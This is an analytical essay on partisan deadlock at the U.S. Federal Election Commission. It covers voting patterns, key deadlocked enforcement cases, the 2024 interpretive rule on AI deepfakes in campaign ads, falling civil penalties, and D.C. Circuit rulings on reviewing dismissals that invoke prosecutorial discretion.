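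The commissioners disagreed about what had gone wrong. NationofChange's *Federal Election Commission lays bare internal conflicts and challenges* (2019) describes the letters they sent when Congress asked about the agency's greatest challenge. Weintraub blamed colleagues with an "ideological opposition" to the agency and its law, and said the problem began 11 years earlier, in 2008. Hunter and Petersen replied that people were mistaking respect for the rule of law and the First Amendment for hostility to enforcement. Weintraub was not a neutral witness, but the vote counts support her date.

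In most of the 24 deadlocked cases of 2008–2009, the Democrats voted for what the General Counsel had recommended and the Republicans voted against it. If the staff were applying roughly the same standards as before, this suggests that the Republicans changed their position more than the Democrats did. The Democrats also shifted somewhat, since in some cases they wanted to go further than the staff advised.

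The divisions continued, at least at first, after one Republican and one Democrat replaced earlier appointees in October 2013, which suggests that those appointees were not the whole problem. Roll Call's *With New Commissioners, FEC Deadlocks on Bitcoins and Tea Party Opinions* (2013) reports that the commissioners split along party lines twice on November 21, three weeks after the newcomers' first meeting. They split over a request to use bitcoin in campaigns and a Tea Party group's request for an exemption from disclosure. A plausible reason comes from the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favors stricter rules, which says in a passage quoted by Accountable.US (2023) that the party leaders who pick the commissioners increasingly disagree about what the existing law means. This polarization better explains why the divisions lasted than why they appeared so suddenly.

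Still, individual commissioners can break the pattern. Washington Examiner's *GOP unity on FEC shattered, future uncertain* (2021) reports that in February 2021 the Republican Allen Dickerson joined three Democrats in a 4–1 vote to investigate a political action committee that supported Donald Trump. Lindenbaum later crossed over to vote with the Republicans.

The law also changed in January 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that corporations and unions could spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they acted independently of candidates. The Court upheld rules that require disclosure. The FEC's troubles began before this decision, although people often date them to it, since the 24 deadlocks the Congressional Research Service counted came earlier. In 8 of those 24, the main issue was whether a group should have registered as a political committee, which would have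 required it to report its donors and spending, and Congress had not settled that question.

*Citizens United* probably gave the commissioners many more occasions to disagree. Ravel puts federal campaign spending from undisclosed sources at more than $800 million between the decision and early 2017, and several of the deadlocks she describes involve groups or companies that kept their donors secret. The timing is at least consistent with this explanation, since a complaint about the 2010 election could easily take until 2013 to close, which is when deadlocks jumped in her data. Some of these disputes concern hard questions on which reasonable lawyers differ. Franz noted in 2009, for example, that how one reads the First Amendment partly determines whether an advertisement counts as campaign spending when it discusses a political issue and mentions a candidate.

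Two smaller causes may have raised the deadlock percentages. In 2000 the FEC began moving late reports and minor violations out of the MUR process, which left a higher proportion of difficult cases. Franz expected this to make voting more contentious, and it may have, but a change made in 2000 cannot explain a jump in 2008. The second possible cause is vacancies. In *The Toothless Tiger*, Sebold found less consensus when fewer commissioners were present. Sebold also found more consensus when more Republicans were present, but this is harder to interpret because agreeing to dismiss a case also counts as consensus.

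The 2008 appointments seem to have triggered the increase in deadlocks. They brought into the open a dispute about how far campaign finance law reaches. *Citizens United* widened that dispute, and party leaders prolonged it by choosing successors with similar views.

### Do commissioners protect their own parties?

Commissioners may vote along party lines out of party loyalty or because they share a view of regulation. A Republican commissioner loyal to the party would block cases against Republicans and pursue cases against Democrats, while one who simply favored less regulation would block both. Ravel cites an NBC News analysis of votes on whether to authorize an investigation, in cases closed since 2015, in which the Republicans voted together 98 percent of the time and the other three commissioners 87 percent. Either motive could produce those numbers, so counting how often a bloc votes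 together cannot distinguish between them.

The identity of the accused is a better test of whether commissioners were protecting their political allies, and the votes suggest they were not. In all 24 deadlocked cases of 2008–2009, Democrats voted for more enforcement and Republicans for less, regardless of who was accused. Democratic commissioners voted to pursue the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the Arizona State Democratic Central Committee and the Democratic politician Kirsten Gillibrand, and Republican commissioners voted against it. The two sides took the same positions on Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and Lindsey Graham's Senate campaign, both Republican.

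Smith and Keating say that Republican commissioners have often let Democrats off in this way. They are defending the FEC's structure, but the list of cases supports their claim. So does reporting quoted on Election Law Blog, which describes Republican appointees blocking enforcement against both parties because they oppose regulation in general. The New York Times, in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *FEC Rules By Not Acting* (2014), counted more than 200 split votes in six years and similarly attributed them to an ideological divide over how aggressively to regulate political money.

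The deregulatory majority of 2024 fits the same explanation. According to Portside, which reprinted the news report on that majority, many of the rulings came at the request of Marc Elias, one of the Democratic Party's most prominent lawyers. Sean Cooksey, the Republican chairman, was delighted with the results and said "the deregulators are winning". He was willing to grant a Democratic lawyer's requests because they would loosen the rules for everyone.

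Franz's older data do show party loyalty, however. For each party, he estimated the chance that at least one of its commissioners would withhold a yes vote, depending on who had accused whom. The chance of a Democratic dissent was 39 percent when a Republican complaint led to a fine against a Democrat, but 18 percent when a Democratic complaint led to a fine against a Republican. In cases that ended with a fine, Republican commissioners were about equally likely to dissent whichever party was accused (22 and 20 percent). In cases without a fine, they were nearly twice as likely to dissent when a Republican had accused a Democrat as when a Democrat had accused a Republican (28 percent versus 15 percent), perhaps because some wanted to pursue the Democrat further.

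Franz's estimates count absences and recusals as dissents, and a no vote could mean that a commissioner thought a penalty was too small or too large. Most of the motions also passed, so any party loyalty appeared in occasional dissents on a commission that usually agreed. The estimates still suggest that partisanship affected individual votes, even though it rarely caused a tie. Foley's update measures how closely commissioners vote with their colleagues but does not retest whom they favor. For the years since 2008, the evidence against simple favoritism therefore comes mostly from the 24 deadlocks in a single year and from the accounts of people who followed the commission.

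Franz also tested the suspicion that commissioners of both parties quietly protect the politicians who control their jobs and budget. Incumbents did fare better than challengers. When an advocacy group filed the complaint, the estimated chance of a settlement with a penalty was 15 percent for an incumbent and 26 percent for a challenger. But cases about incumbents and national party committees were among the most divisive, and colluding commissioners should have agreed on them readily. National parties also paid some of the largest fines. Franz thought experienced politicians probably just made fewer mistakes.

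Even a sincere belief in less regulation can help one party more than the other. If a party's supporters rely more heavily on undisclosed money, that party gains when commissioners block disclosure cases against both sides. Party leaders understand this when they recommend nominees, and they can choose people whose honest reading of the law already suits the party without needing anyone willing to bend it.

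## What happens to the law when the commissioners deadlock?

A 3–3 vote on a complaint leaves the accused unpunished and other campaigns guessing about what is legal. A deadlock therefore favors people who want to test the limits of the law, whichever party they support. Ravel describes one complaint that accused the coal company Murray Energy of pressing employees to donate to its chief executive's preferred candidates. Another accused a public workers' union of firing two staff members who would not fully take part in campaigning in their free time. The General Counsel recommended investigating both, but Republican commissioners blocked the investigations, and the FEC never found out whether either accusation was true.

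### The November Fund's rejected settlement

Many of the most important deadlocks concern whether a group is a "political committee" and so must disclose its donors. FECA's definition covers any group that receives contributions or makes expenditures of more than $1,000 in a year to influence a federal election. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court narrowed this to groups that a candidate controls or whose "major purpose" is to elect or defeat candidates. The FEC judges a group's major purpose case by case.

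The November Fund began in 2004, when John Edwards, a former trial lawyer, was the Democratic candidate for vice president. An executive at the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller set it up with officials of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and the Chamber supplied $3 million of its $3.12 million budget. According to Bauerly and Weintraub's *Statement of Reasons in MUR 5541*, the fund spent about $1.17 million on internet advertisements and mailings that attacked Edwards. It spent another $1.51 million on television and radio advertisements that named no candidate but were designed to complement the attacks.

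In March 2005 the commissioners voted 4–2 to find reason to believe that the fund should have registered and that the Chamber had made an illegal corporate contribution. The investigation lasted several years and produced thousands of pages of documents. The commission then told its lawyers to negotiate, and the fund signed a settlement.

The General Counsel recommended accepting the settlement, but on October 21, 2008, the three Republicans who had joined the commission that summer voted no. FEC's *MUR #5541* lists a 3–3 vote on the settlement, another 3–3 vote on taking no further action, and a 5–0 vote to close the file. Neither side got the outcome it preferred, but closing the file gave the Republicans nearly everything they wanted.

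In *Statement of Reasons in MUR 5541*, Petersen, Hunter and McGahn argued that the fund's advertisements never expressly told anyone how to vote, and that almost two-thirds of its money had gone to overhead and to advertisements that mentioned no federal candidate. They also argued that the case against the fund was circular, since it treated the fund as a political committee because it had received "contributions", and treated the money as contributions because it went to a political committee.

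Bauerly and Weintraub replied that the FEC had used the same legal theory in several earlier settlements, including one in which America Coming Together, a pro-Kerry group, paid $775,000. The Republicans thought those settlements proved little, since the groups had settled to avoid the cost of a lawsuit.

The Republicans had a reasonable legal argument, particularly after a 2007 Supreme Court decision gave issue advertisements more protection. But they did not change the rule, which would have taken four votes. Groups that settled earlier had paid under a standard that three commissioners now refused to apply, and the next group had no official statement of what would replace it.

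### Sekhon's refunded check

The same three Republicans rejected a second settlement, which involved much less money. A.J. Sekhon, a doctor and Army reservist, ran for a House seat in California as a Democrat in 2006, raised less than $200,000 and lost by about two to one. Campaigns must report the occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200, or show that they made "best efforts" to find out. FEC staff found this information inadequate in 219 of 245 entries, mostly because the campaign had written "self" for both occupation and employer.

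Five commissioners voted unanimously in December 2007 to find reason to believe that a campaign had broken the law. The campaign signed a settlement and sent a check. When the agreement came up for approval in September 2008, the commissioners split 3–3. They closed the file the next month, and the FEC refunded the check, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Bauerly and Weintraub, in *Statement of Reasons*, said that the commission had discarded the agreement "despite a clear and undisputed violation of the law". Petersen, Hunter and McGahn, in *Statement of Reasons*, saw a beginner's mistake, possibly a software fault, that the staff had counted 219 times. The case arose from the staff's own review of Sekhon's reports; no one had filed a complaint against him. Under the procedures of the time, he had no chance to respond before the commissioners voted to proceed.

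The Republicans compared Sekhon with Kay Hagan, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in 2008 after raising about $8.5 million. Hagan's campaign left out donor information for 36 percent of the itemized contributions in one report and 19 percent in another. Its lawyers explained the steps it had taken to collect the information, and the commissioners dismissed the case 5–0 with a caution, as the General Counsel had recommended.

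The comparison is a good reason to treat Sekhon more gently. The Republicans estimated that Hagan's incomplete entries covered more money than Sekhon had raised in total. They would have preferred to send the case to the dispute resolution program, but by the time it reached them they could only accept or reject the settlement. Rejecting it left other small campaigns with no official answer about how to report self-employed donors. Neither side published its reasons until June 2009, more than seven months after the case closed.

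### The American Action Network's donors

The American Action Network is a nonprofit that the tax code classifies as a "social welfare" organization. Such groups can run political advertisements without naming most of their donors, unless they qualify as political committees. In 2012 CREW filed a complaint saying that the network should have registered as a political committee. The General Counsel calculated that the network had spent more than $17 million on federal campaign activity between 2009 and 2011, about 63 percent of its total spending, and recommended an investigation.

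The commissioners split 3–3 in 2014 and closed the case. They disagreed mainly over which advertisements counted as campaigning. Some of the network's spending went to advertisements that openly supported or opposed a candidate. Much of the rest paid for "electioneering communications", broadcasts that name a candidate shortly before an election without expressly asking for a vote. The Republicans treated many of these broadcasts as discussion of issues. According to CREW (2022), the broadcasts attacked candidates and urged voters to express their displeasure "in November".

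A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the dismissal was contrary to law, writing that the commissioners' reading of the advertisements "blinks reality". The FEC dismissed the complaint again and lost in court again. It dismissed the complaint a third time after one commissioner blocked the vote to proceed; the commission had four members by then. CREW was back in court in October 2022, twelve years after the 2010 election, and the FEC had still not taken the first step toward an investigation.

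An investigation might not have been enough. Ravel describes a similar case involving the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, a nonprofit that had told the Internal Revenue Service it had no plans to influence elections. The commissioners deadlocked on whether it should have registered, but agreed unanimously to investigate whether it had failed to report some of its advertisements. The staff found that it had spent at least 85 percent of its 2010 money, or $4.77 million, on advertising. A consultant described its work as supporting Republican candidates in key districts. The commissioners deadlocked again on registration and split 3–3 on opening settlement talks, even about the reporting violation they had all agreed to investigate. Ravel was one of the three who wanted to proceed, so her account is not impartial, but the votes suggest that the commissioners disagreed more about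 the law than the facts.

### AI deepfakes in campaign advertising

Commissioners can also deadlock over whether to write a rule. In 2023 they deadlocked over a petition about deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, video or audio made with artificial intelligence. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, had asked the FEC to make clear that FECA's provision on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign advertisements. The provision bars candidates and their agents from posing as another candidate or party in a damaging way, and bars anyone from posing as a candidate's or party's representative to raise money.

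On June 22, 2023, the commissioners voted on whether to ask for public comments, which would not have committed them to a rule. An FEC press release (2023) says only that the motion did not get four votes. Roll Call's *Effort to regulate ‘deepfake’ political ads moves forward* (2023) reports that all three Republicans voted against it. One of them, Allen Dickerson, argued that the FEC had no authority over deepfakes and that the petitioners "should take this up with Congress", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators’ Scrutiny*. Democrats replied that the commission seldom refuses to hear from the public, and that the comments might have helped it decide whether it had the authority.

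Public Citizen tried again on July 13. According to the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the new petition asked the commission to amend a regulation so that the ban would cover deliberately false AI content about other candidates or parties, unless the ad clearly disclosed that AI had generated it. Fifty members of Congress urged the commission to allow comments. On August 10 the commissioners voted 6–0 to do so, and they received more than 2,000.

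A year later, the three Republicans proposed their own draft decision on the petition, which the commissioners put off at two meetings. An FEC agenda then lists a second draft, dated September 10, 2024, from two Republicans (Dickerson and Trey Trainor) and two Democrats (Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum). On September 19 the commission voted 5–1 not to write a new regulation and to issue an "interpretive rule" explaining the existing one. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) reports that Weintraub cast the only vote against. *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, from the political consultants' trade group AAPC, also mentions a 3–1 vote that day, with two abstentions, on whether to start a rulemaking, but three votes were too few to decide that question either way.

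Under the interpretive rule, the ban is "technology neutral", so it covers AI just as it covers a forged signature or an altered document, according to FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). The rule adds no new prohibition, and Sean Cooksey, the Republican chairman, described it as non-binding guidance. Because the ban on impersonating opponents applies only to candidates and their agents, it does not cover a deepfake by an independent group unless the group also poses as a campaign to raise money. The commission said it would decide case by case how the law applies to particular technologies, and each case would need four votes.

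The June 2023 deadlock delayed the petition by only seven weeks, and a bipartisan majority later made the final decision not to write a regulation. The four-vote rule still shaped the bargain, because three Republicans could block a binding regulation but could not dispose of the petition without a Democrat.

Lindenbaum and Broussard, in *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*, called the result an important bipartisan step. Public Citizen called it "a compromised position". According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024), Weintraub argued that the FEC could have had a rule in place before the November 2024 election if it had moved faster. Weintraub may be right about the timetable, but a fourth commissioner probably would not have voted for a rule. Cooksey thought a new rule would exceed the agency's authority, and that the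 agency had too little experience with AI to write one.

The 2024 decision added no new rules for AI to federal campaign finance regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*. The FEC lost its quorum on April 30, 2025, and has since been unable to write such rules or open an investigation under its own interpretation.

### Why lawyers treat a tied advisory opinion as permission

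A campaign whose request for an advisory opinion ends in a 3–3 vote gets no legal protection, but many campaign lawyers would still tell it to go ahead. Anthony Herman, a former General Counsel of the FEC, wrote on the blog Inside Political Law that for the person asking, a tie is "nearly as good as a win". The vote shows that four commissioners are unlikely to agree to open a case over the conduct. Herman also thinks that basic fairness would prevent a later commission from punishing someone who had asked first.

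Lawyers can draw much the same conclusion from a deadlocked enforcement case. Ravel describes a complaint about a nonprofit that had spent nearly $900,000 on political attack advertisements without reporting it. Three Republicans decided that the group did not have to report videos it had put online without paying another website to carry them. Three Democrats disagreed, and the case closed. Anyone planning a similar campaign could see that three commissioners would probably vote against penalizing it. The New York Times, quoted by Ravel, called the result "a rapidly expanding universe of unofficial law".

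This unofficial law can change. Federal courts ruled in 1995 and 2012 that people whose requests had ended in deadlock could challenge the FEC's rules in court, because they still risked enforcement if a commissioner changed their mind, or a new one arrived, before the five-year limit for bringing a case ran out. Herman considers these rulings unrealistic. The Congressional Research Service reports that practitioners are divided. Some treat a deadlock as an opportunity to test the law, and others treat it as an unanswered question.

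The Justice Department can also prosecute without the FEC's votes. It would presumably struggle to prove that someone knowingly broke a rule when the commissioners themselves disagreed about what the rule meant, but a defendant would have to make that argument in a criminal case.

Rivals can also sue. *A Lookback at the Federal Election Commission in 2024*, by Holtzman Vogel, a law firm that advises campaigns, describes a request by the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee for an opinion on a joint fundraising practice. After the FEC failed to issue one, the party's House campaign committee sued the agency, asking the court to declare that the practice involved contributions from the party to its candidates. The judge denied a preliminary injunction before the election, but the suit continued.

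Herman is probably right that the risk is small for a campaign that has good lawyers and is willing to take it. A cautious campaign, or one that cannot afford such advice, may forgo something that its opponent does. In *Fixing the FEC*, the Brennan Center for Justice makes a similar point about political outsiders and says that officeholders in both parties have faced criminal charges that clearer guidance might have prevented.

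The Brennan Center suggests that the FEC's reputation for deadlock has discouraged people from asking for opinions. Requests fell from a high of 147 in 1980 to 13 in 2017. But most of that drop came before deadlocks became common. Between July 2008 and June 2009, the FEC considered only 29 requests. People probably had more questions when the law was new. Deadlock may explain some of the later decline.

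### Why did civil penalties fall?

Ravel reports that civil penalties in MURs fell nearly 90 percent, from more than $5.5 million in fiscal year 2006 to about $595,000 in fiscal year 2016. The Brennan Center blames deadlocks for the decline. Deadlocks did prevent some penalties, including those that the November Fund and Sekhon had agreed to pay. They also weaken the FEC's position in negotiations, because a respondent who expects a 3–3 vote has little reason to accept a large fine.

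Ravel gives another example from the 2012 election. Several companies had donated to super PACs, apparently on behalf of people who wanted to remain anonymous. One donor admitted forming a company solely to hide a contribution, which the Brennan Center puts at $1 million. Three commissioners made more than ten motions to investigate over almost four years, and all failed. The Brennan Center says all six commissioners appear to have agreed that this donor broke the law.

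But 2006 is a misleading year to start from. In April of that year the mortgage company Freddie Mac agreed to pay $3.8 million, then the largest civil penalty in the FEC's history. That penalty presumably accounts for about two-thirds of the 2006 total. Without it, fines would have fallen from roughly $1.7 million to $595,000 in 2016, or about 65 percent. The 2016 figure also covers only one year, and the fines in the Jeb Bush super PAC case alone later exceeded it.

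The law had also changed, because *Citizens United* had legalized some spending that might once have brought a penalty. Petersen, Hunter and McGahn also pointed to a case in which the FEC had asked for more than $300,000 and the court had awarded it $7,000. In their view, total penalties are a poor measure of enforcement, since large fines may mean that the agency has not explained the rules well.

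Penalties can be low even when the commissioners agree. The Brennan Center notes that the Bush super PAC's share of the fines was less than a third of the $1.3 million illegal contribution and less than 0.3 percent of what the group raised for the 2016 election.

Deadlock probably explains a substantial part of the fall that remains after excluding Freddie Mac. Disputes over political committees had produced some of the large settlements before 2008, and the commissioners later split on disputes of that kind. Two annual totals are not enough to estimate the size of the effect reliably. A better test would compare the penalties staff proposed with those the commissioners approved, but the Congressional Research Service says that votes on proposed amounts are not public.

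### Do campaigns still obey the law?

Defenders of the FEC reply that campaigns would ignore the law if the agency had stopped enforcing it. Blackburn, in *Delusions about “Dysfunction”*, a paper from an advocacy group that Bradley Smith founded, says that campaigns still refuse donations above the legal limit, then $2,700 per election, and still report their donors' names, addresses and employers. Blackburn adds that the FEC's critics rely on this information when they write about money in politics.

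Blackburn offers no data to support the claim that political actors "meticulously" follow the rules, but it is plausible for routine reporting. Even Sekhon and Hagan filed reports that disclosed the contributions. However, a large share of their campaigns' entries for donors' jobs and employers were incomplete, which suggests that "meticulously" is too generous.

The FEC also enforces routine reporting rules through its Administrative Fine Program, which largely avoids deadlock. The FEC's *Administrative Fine #1706* lists a $300 fine against Sekhon's campaign over its 2006 year-end report. The FEC imposed the fine in 2007, a year before the commissioners deadlocked over the campaign's other reports, and the campaign paid it in full.

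Commissioners can also agree on errors like Sekhon's. In June 2023, the day before they deadlocked on deepfakes, they approved audit findings against a union's political committee, partly over how it reported donors' occupations and employers.

Campaigns have other reasons to obey the contribution limits. A candidate who openly took an illegal donation would be easy for opponents to attack and might face prosecution. Obeying the limits has also become easier, because a donor who has given the maximum to a candidate can give unlimited sums to a super PAC, or to a nonprofit that does not name its donors. Widespread compliance is therefore weak evidence that the FEC deters violations.

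Deadlock has mostly weakened the parts of the law whose meaning is in dispute, such as the rules on when a nonprofit must register and how closely a super PAC may work with a candidate. Blackburn is right that this has not made the whole law unenforceable, but a lot of money can move through those gaps. The Brennan Center estimates that more than $1 billion from undisclosed sources went into federal elections between 2010 and 2019. Some of that spending was legal under any reading of the rules, so deadlock does not explain all of it.

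### How deadlock blocks deregulation

Commissioners who want looser rules also need four votes. The Brennan Center reported in 2019 that a proposal to relax the rules on political party fundraising had made no progress since 2015. Republican commissioners could stop the FEC from enforcing a regulation they disliked, but they could not repeal it, so cautious campaigns continued to follow it.

Alamo PAC, a committee run by the Republican senator John Cornyn, asked the FEC whether it could open a separate account, with its own contribution limit, to pay for independent spending (FEC, 2023). The commissioners voted on three draft answers in August 2023, and none received four votes. Herman's reasoning suggests that Alamo PAC could have opened the account at little risk, but without an opinion it had no guarantee.

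Michael Toner, a former Republican commissioner, told the Brennan Center that most political operatives on both sides would rather have a clear answer, even one they dislike. The Republican commissioners could give such answers in 2024 only because a Democrat cast the fourth vote.

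## Can a court overrule a deadlock?

A court can set aside a dismissal that follows a deadlock, but it can now rarely review one. FECA lets a complainant ask the federal district court in Washington to declare a dismissal "contrary to law", and judges have applied that provision to deadlocks since the 1980s. In 2018, however, the D.C. Circuit, which hears appeals in these cases, refused to review a dismissal based on prosecutorial discretion, an agency's choice not to pursue a case for reasons such as cost or priority, whatever the merits. In 2021 it refused again, although discretion was only a small part of the explanation for the dismissal. Commissioners who block a case can therefore usually prevent judicial review by citing discretion. The full court agreed in 2024 to reconsider, but it had not ruled by August 2026.

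### What a judge can order

Courts rarely review an agency's refusal to bring a case. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals, since the agency knows more than a judge about its budget, priorities and chances of winning. Congress can override that presumption by statute, and it did so in FECA, which is unusual in expressly allowing a private party to challenge a decision not to enforce.

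If the complainant wins, the court can give the FEC 30 days to comply with its ruling. The court cannot cast a fourth vote or compel an investigation, and the commissioners may deadlock again. But if the FEC fails to comply, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly in a citizen suit.

In a partial dissent from Rao's opinion in *End Citizens United PAC v. Federal Election Commission* (2024), Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that Congress required a bipartisan majority so that neither party could use enforcement against the other. In her view, Congress added court review so that a minority of commissioners could not nullify the law by refusing to act, and private suits in case the commission remained stuck even after losing in court. This is a sensible reading of the statute's structure, though the House committee's 1976 defense of the four-vote rule is little evidence that Congress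 planned it that way.

### Whose reasons count?

A judge needs to know the reasons for a dismissal to decide whether it was lawful, but after a 3–3 vote the commission as a whole has none. The FEC once argued that courts should therefore treat a deadlock as an exercise of prosecutorial discretion and not review it.

The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *DCCC v. FEC* (1987), in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg. It required the commissioners who had voted against the General Counsel's recommendation to explain their votes, so that a court could tell whether "reason or caprice determined the dismissal". Ginsburg did not decide whether courts could review every deadlock. A year later, *Common Cause v. FEC* confirmed that commissioners must provide a statement of reasons in such cases. *FEC v. NRSC* (1992) then established that a court can review a 3–3 dismissal "like any other".

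Courts call the commissioners who voted against enforcement the "controlling commissioners" and treat their statement of reasons as the agency's own, even though half the commission may have rejected those reasons. This makes practical sense because those commissioners stopped the case, so only their reasons can explain why it stopped. In the November Fund case, for example, a court would have looked to the statement by Petersen, Hunter and McGahn and treated the reply by Bauerly and Weintraub as something like a dissent.

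As Pillard points out, the court in *Common Cause* also said in a footnote that an official commission decision takes at least a 4–2 vote, so a statement by three commissioners is not an official decision. Under that view, the controlling commissioners' statement helps a court understand the outcome but does not have the authority of the whole agency. That distinction became important once commissioners began using their statements to prevent review.

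Judges apply the test from *Orloski v. FEC* (1986). A dismissal is contrary to law if the FEC misinterpreted FECA, or if it read the statute permissibly but its dismissal was "arbitrary or capricious, or an abuse of discretion". A judge might use the second part against commissioners who ignored strong evidence, but that part is hard to meet. Courts presume that the FEC acted validly and step in only if it lacked substantial evidence or made a clear error of judgment.

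The Supreme Court endorsed this kind of review in *FEC v. Akins* (1998), when it allowed a group of voters to challenge a dismissal. The Court said that FECA "explicitly indicates" that the usual presumption against review does not apply. It also said that the FEC might have used its discretion not to pursue the case even if it had agreed with the voters about the law. In the later dispute, judges on one side have cited the first statement and judges on the other side have cited the second.

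### The 2018 ruling on discretion

The new rule began with the case of the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, the nonprofit that the FEC had investigated over unreported advertisements. The group had told the Internal Revenue Service that it was shutting down four years before the FEC closed the case. By the time of the closing, its money was gone, its lawyer had resigned, and nobody could legally act for it. The deadline for bringing a case had also passed or was about to. The controlling commissioners cited these facts and said that closing the file was prudent.

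CREW, which had filed the complaint, sued. In 2018, in a decision known as *Commission on Hope*, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit held that it could not review the dismissal. FECA provides that the FEC "may" sue a violator but sets no test for when it should, so the judges had no legal standard for reviewing that choice. Pillard, who dissented, later wrote that no party had briefed this theory and that the FEC itself had disclaimed it.

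The result is easy to defend on those facts, since an investigation would probably have produced neither a penalty nor a registered committee. But the majority went further than the facts required, suggesting that a court could review a dismissal only if the commissioners had based it "entirely" on their interpretation of the statute.

In a statement excerpted on Election Law Blog, an FEC commissioner quickly warned that colleagues could now avoid review by adding "a few newly conjured magic words" to any dismissal. The commissioner described adverse court rulings as one of the only ways to force big cases forward. Even Judge Thomas Griffith, who agreed in 2019 that the full court should not rehear the case, wrote that the decision seemed contrary to Congress's intent if it ruled out review altogether.

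### Seven words about New Models

Another CREW case tested that warning. In 2012, the nonprofit New Models gave nearly $3.1 million, or 68.5 percent of its spending that year, to super PACs. CREW complained in 2014 that New Models should have registered as a political committee and disclosed its finances. The General Counsel agreed that there was reason to believe this and recommended an investigation.

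One of the commission's six seats was empty and one commissioner was recused. Steven Walther and Ellen Weintraub voted to proceed, while Lee Goodman and Caroline Hunter voted against. All four then voted to dismiss the complaint. Goodman and Hunter were the controlling commissioners, so their views became the FEC's official explanation.

They wrote 31 single-spaced pages with 138 footnotes, about 14,500 words, arguing that New Models was not a political committee. They said that it had not crossed the $1,000 threshold in contributions or expenditures and that its major purpose was not to elect candidates, and they called each ground "independently sufficient". To judge the group's major purpose, they looked at its whole history rather than at 2012 alone. Over that history, gifts to political committees made up less than 20 percent of its expenses.

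A federal judge had already rejected a similar approach in 2016, ruling in a case over the American Action Network that the FEC acted contrary to law by focusing only on a group's lifetime spending and not on the year in question. That ruling did not bind other judges, but it gave CREW a good chance of winning if a court considered the legal analysis.

No court did. In the last sentence of their statement, Goodman and Hunter had followed "For these reasons" with "and in exercise of our prosecutorial discretion". In a footnote of nearly 100 words, they explained that the activity was old and New Models appeared to be inactive, so continuing would be a poor use of resources. The seven-word phrase and the footnote together make up less than 1 percent of the statement. In *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC* (2021), usually called *New Models*, the D.C. Circuit held 2–1, in an opinion by Rao,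 that they were enough to put the entire dismissal beyond review.

### Rao's argument from the separation of powers

Judge Neomi Rao started from the Constitution, which gives the President executive power and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. That power includes deciding whom to prosecute. Rao reasoned that the same principle protects an agency's decision not to bring a civil case. In her view, the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on court review of agencies, reflects this principle by excluding from review matters "committed to agency discretion by law".

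On this reading, FECA changes very little. Its phrase "contrary to law" resembles the general statute's "not in accordance with law", and the Supreme Court had already held in *Chaney* that those words do not make discretionary choices reviewable. CREW pointed out that *Orloski* lets courts correct an "abuse of discretion". Rao answered that *Orloski* concerned how the FEC applies a legal standard to the facts, not a choice to save money or time.

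That covers purely discretionary dismissals, but the dismissal in New Models rested on both legal and discretionary grounds. Rao relied on a rule that judges may not separately review a legal ruling that is part of an otherwise unreviewable decision. For example, if a criminal prosecutor drops a case and says publicly that the law would not support a conviction, a court cannot review the decision, even though it could easily decide whether the prosecutor was right about the law.

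Rao also reasoned that if a court corrected the legal analysis but left the discretionary reason in place, the FEC could dismiss the case again for that reason. The court's ruling would then be an advisory opinion, which the Constitution forbids federal judges to issue. The reference to discretion was brief, but Rao wrote that judicial review has never depended on "an agency's prose composition".

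The argument is strongest for cases like *Commission on Hope*. If commissioners drop a case only because the respondent has no assets and the deadline is near, a judge has no obvious legal error to correct. An agency that brought every provable case regardless of cost would also waste money it could spend on more serious violations.

The comparison with a criminal prosecutor is less convincing. No statute lets a crime victim ask a court to declare a prosecutor's decision unlawful and then bring the prosecution if the government still refuses. FECA gives complainants a similar procedure for civil violations. A ruling that the controlling commissioners misread the law may therefore matter even if they refuse to change their votes, because a complainant needs that ruling before bringing a citizen suit.

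That answer is incomplete, though, because the complainant may sue only if the FEC fails to "conform" to the court's declaration. It is unclear whether commissioners can conform by dropping the legal theory the judge rejected and dismissing the complaint again on discretion alone. Pillard thinks a refusal to proceed allows a private suit whatever the reason. If Pillard is wrong, some complainants would win in court and still get nothing, as Rao feared. Rao also left open whether the Constitution limits Congress's power to set rules for enforcement decisions, so a stronger statute might not end the dispute.

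### Millett's dissent

Judge Patricia Millett argued in dissent that commissioners could not shield 31 pages of legal conclusions from review by adding a short phrase invoking discretion at the end. She did not dispute that courts should leave genuine exercises of discretion alone. But she reasoned that Congress had provided for review of dismissals without any exception for discretion, and that *DCCC* had already refused to treat a deadlock as automatically discretionary. In her view, *Commission on Hope* did not control because the commissioners there had given no legal analysis to review.

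Millett also doubted that Goodman and Hunter would have dropped the case for practical reasons alone. They had called each of their legal grounds sufficient but had not said the same about discretion, and they had not explained why New Models' inactivity mattered. Their footnote cited a five-year deadline for penalties, but at oral argument the FEC's lawyer would not say that the deadline ruled out every remedy.

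Under a standard rule of administrative law, when an agency gives several reasons for a decision and some are invalid, a court upholds the decision only if the agency would clearly have made it for the valid reasons alone. If the court cannot tell, it sends the case back. Rao applied that test to two legal grounds in the 2024 case, but did not ask in *New Models* whether the discretionary ground would have been enough by itself.

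To show where the majority's rule could lead, Millett imagined three commissioners who decide that the FEC is unconstitutional and dismiss every case before them. If they added a phrase about discretion each time, no court could consider whether they were right about the Constitution.

Commissioners could easily get around Millett's position. If courts can't review a purely discretionary statement but can review one that also includes legal analysis, commissioners who want to avoid review can leave the analysis out. Campaigns would then learn even less about how half the commission reads the law. Rao was also right that counting words is a poor test, since a single sentence about an expired deadline can be a good reason to drop a case.

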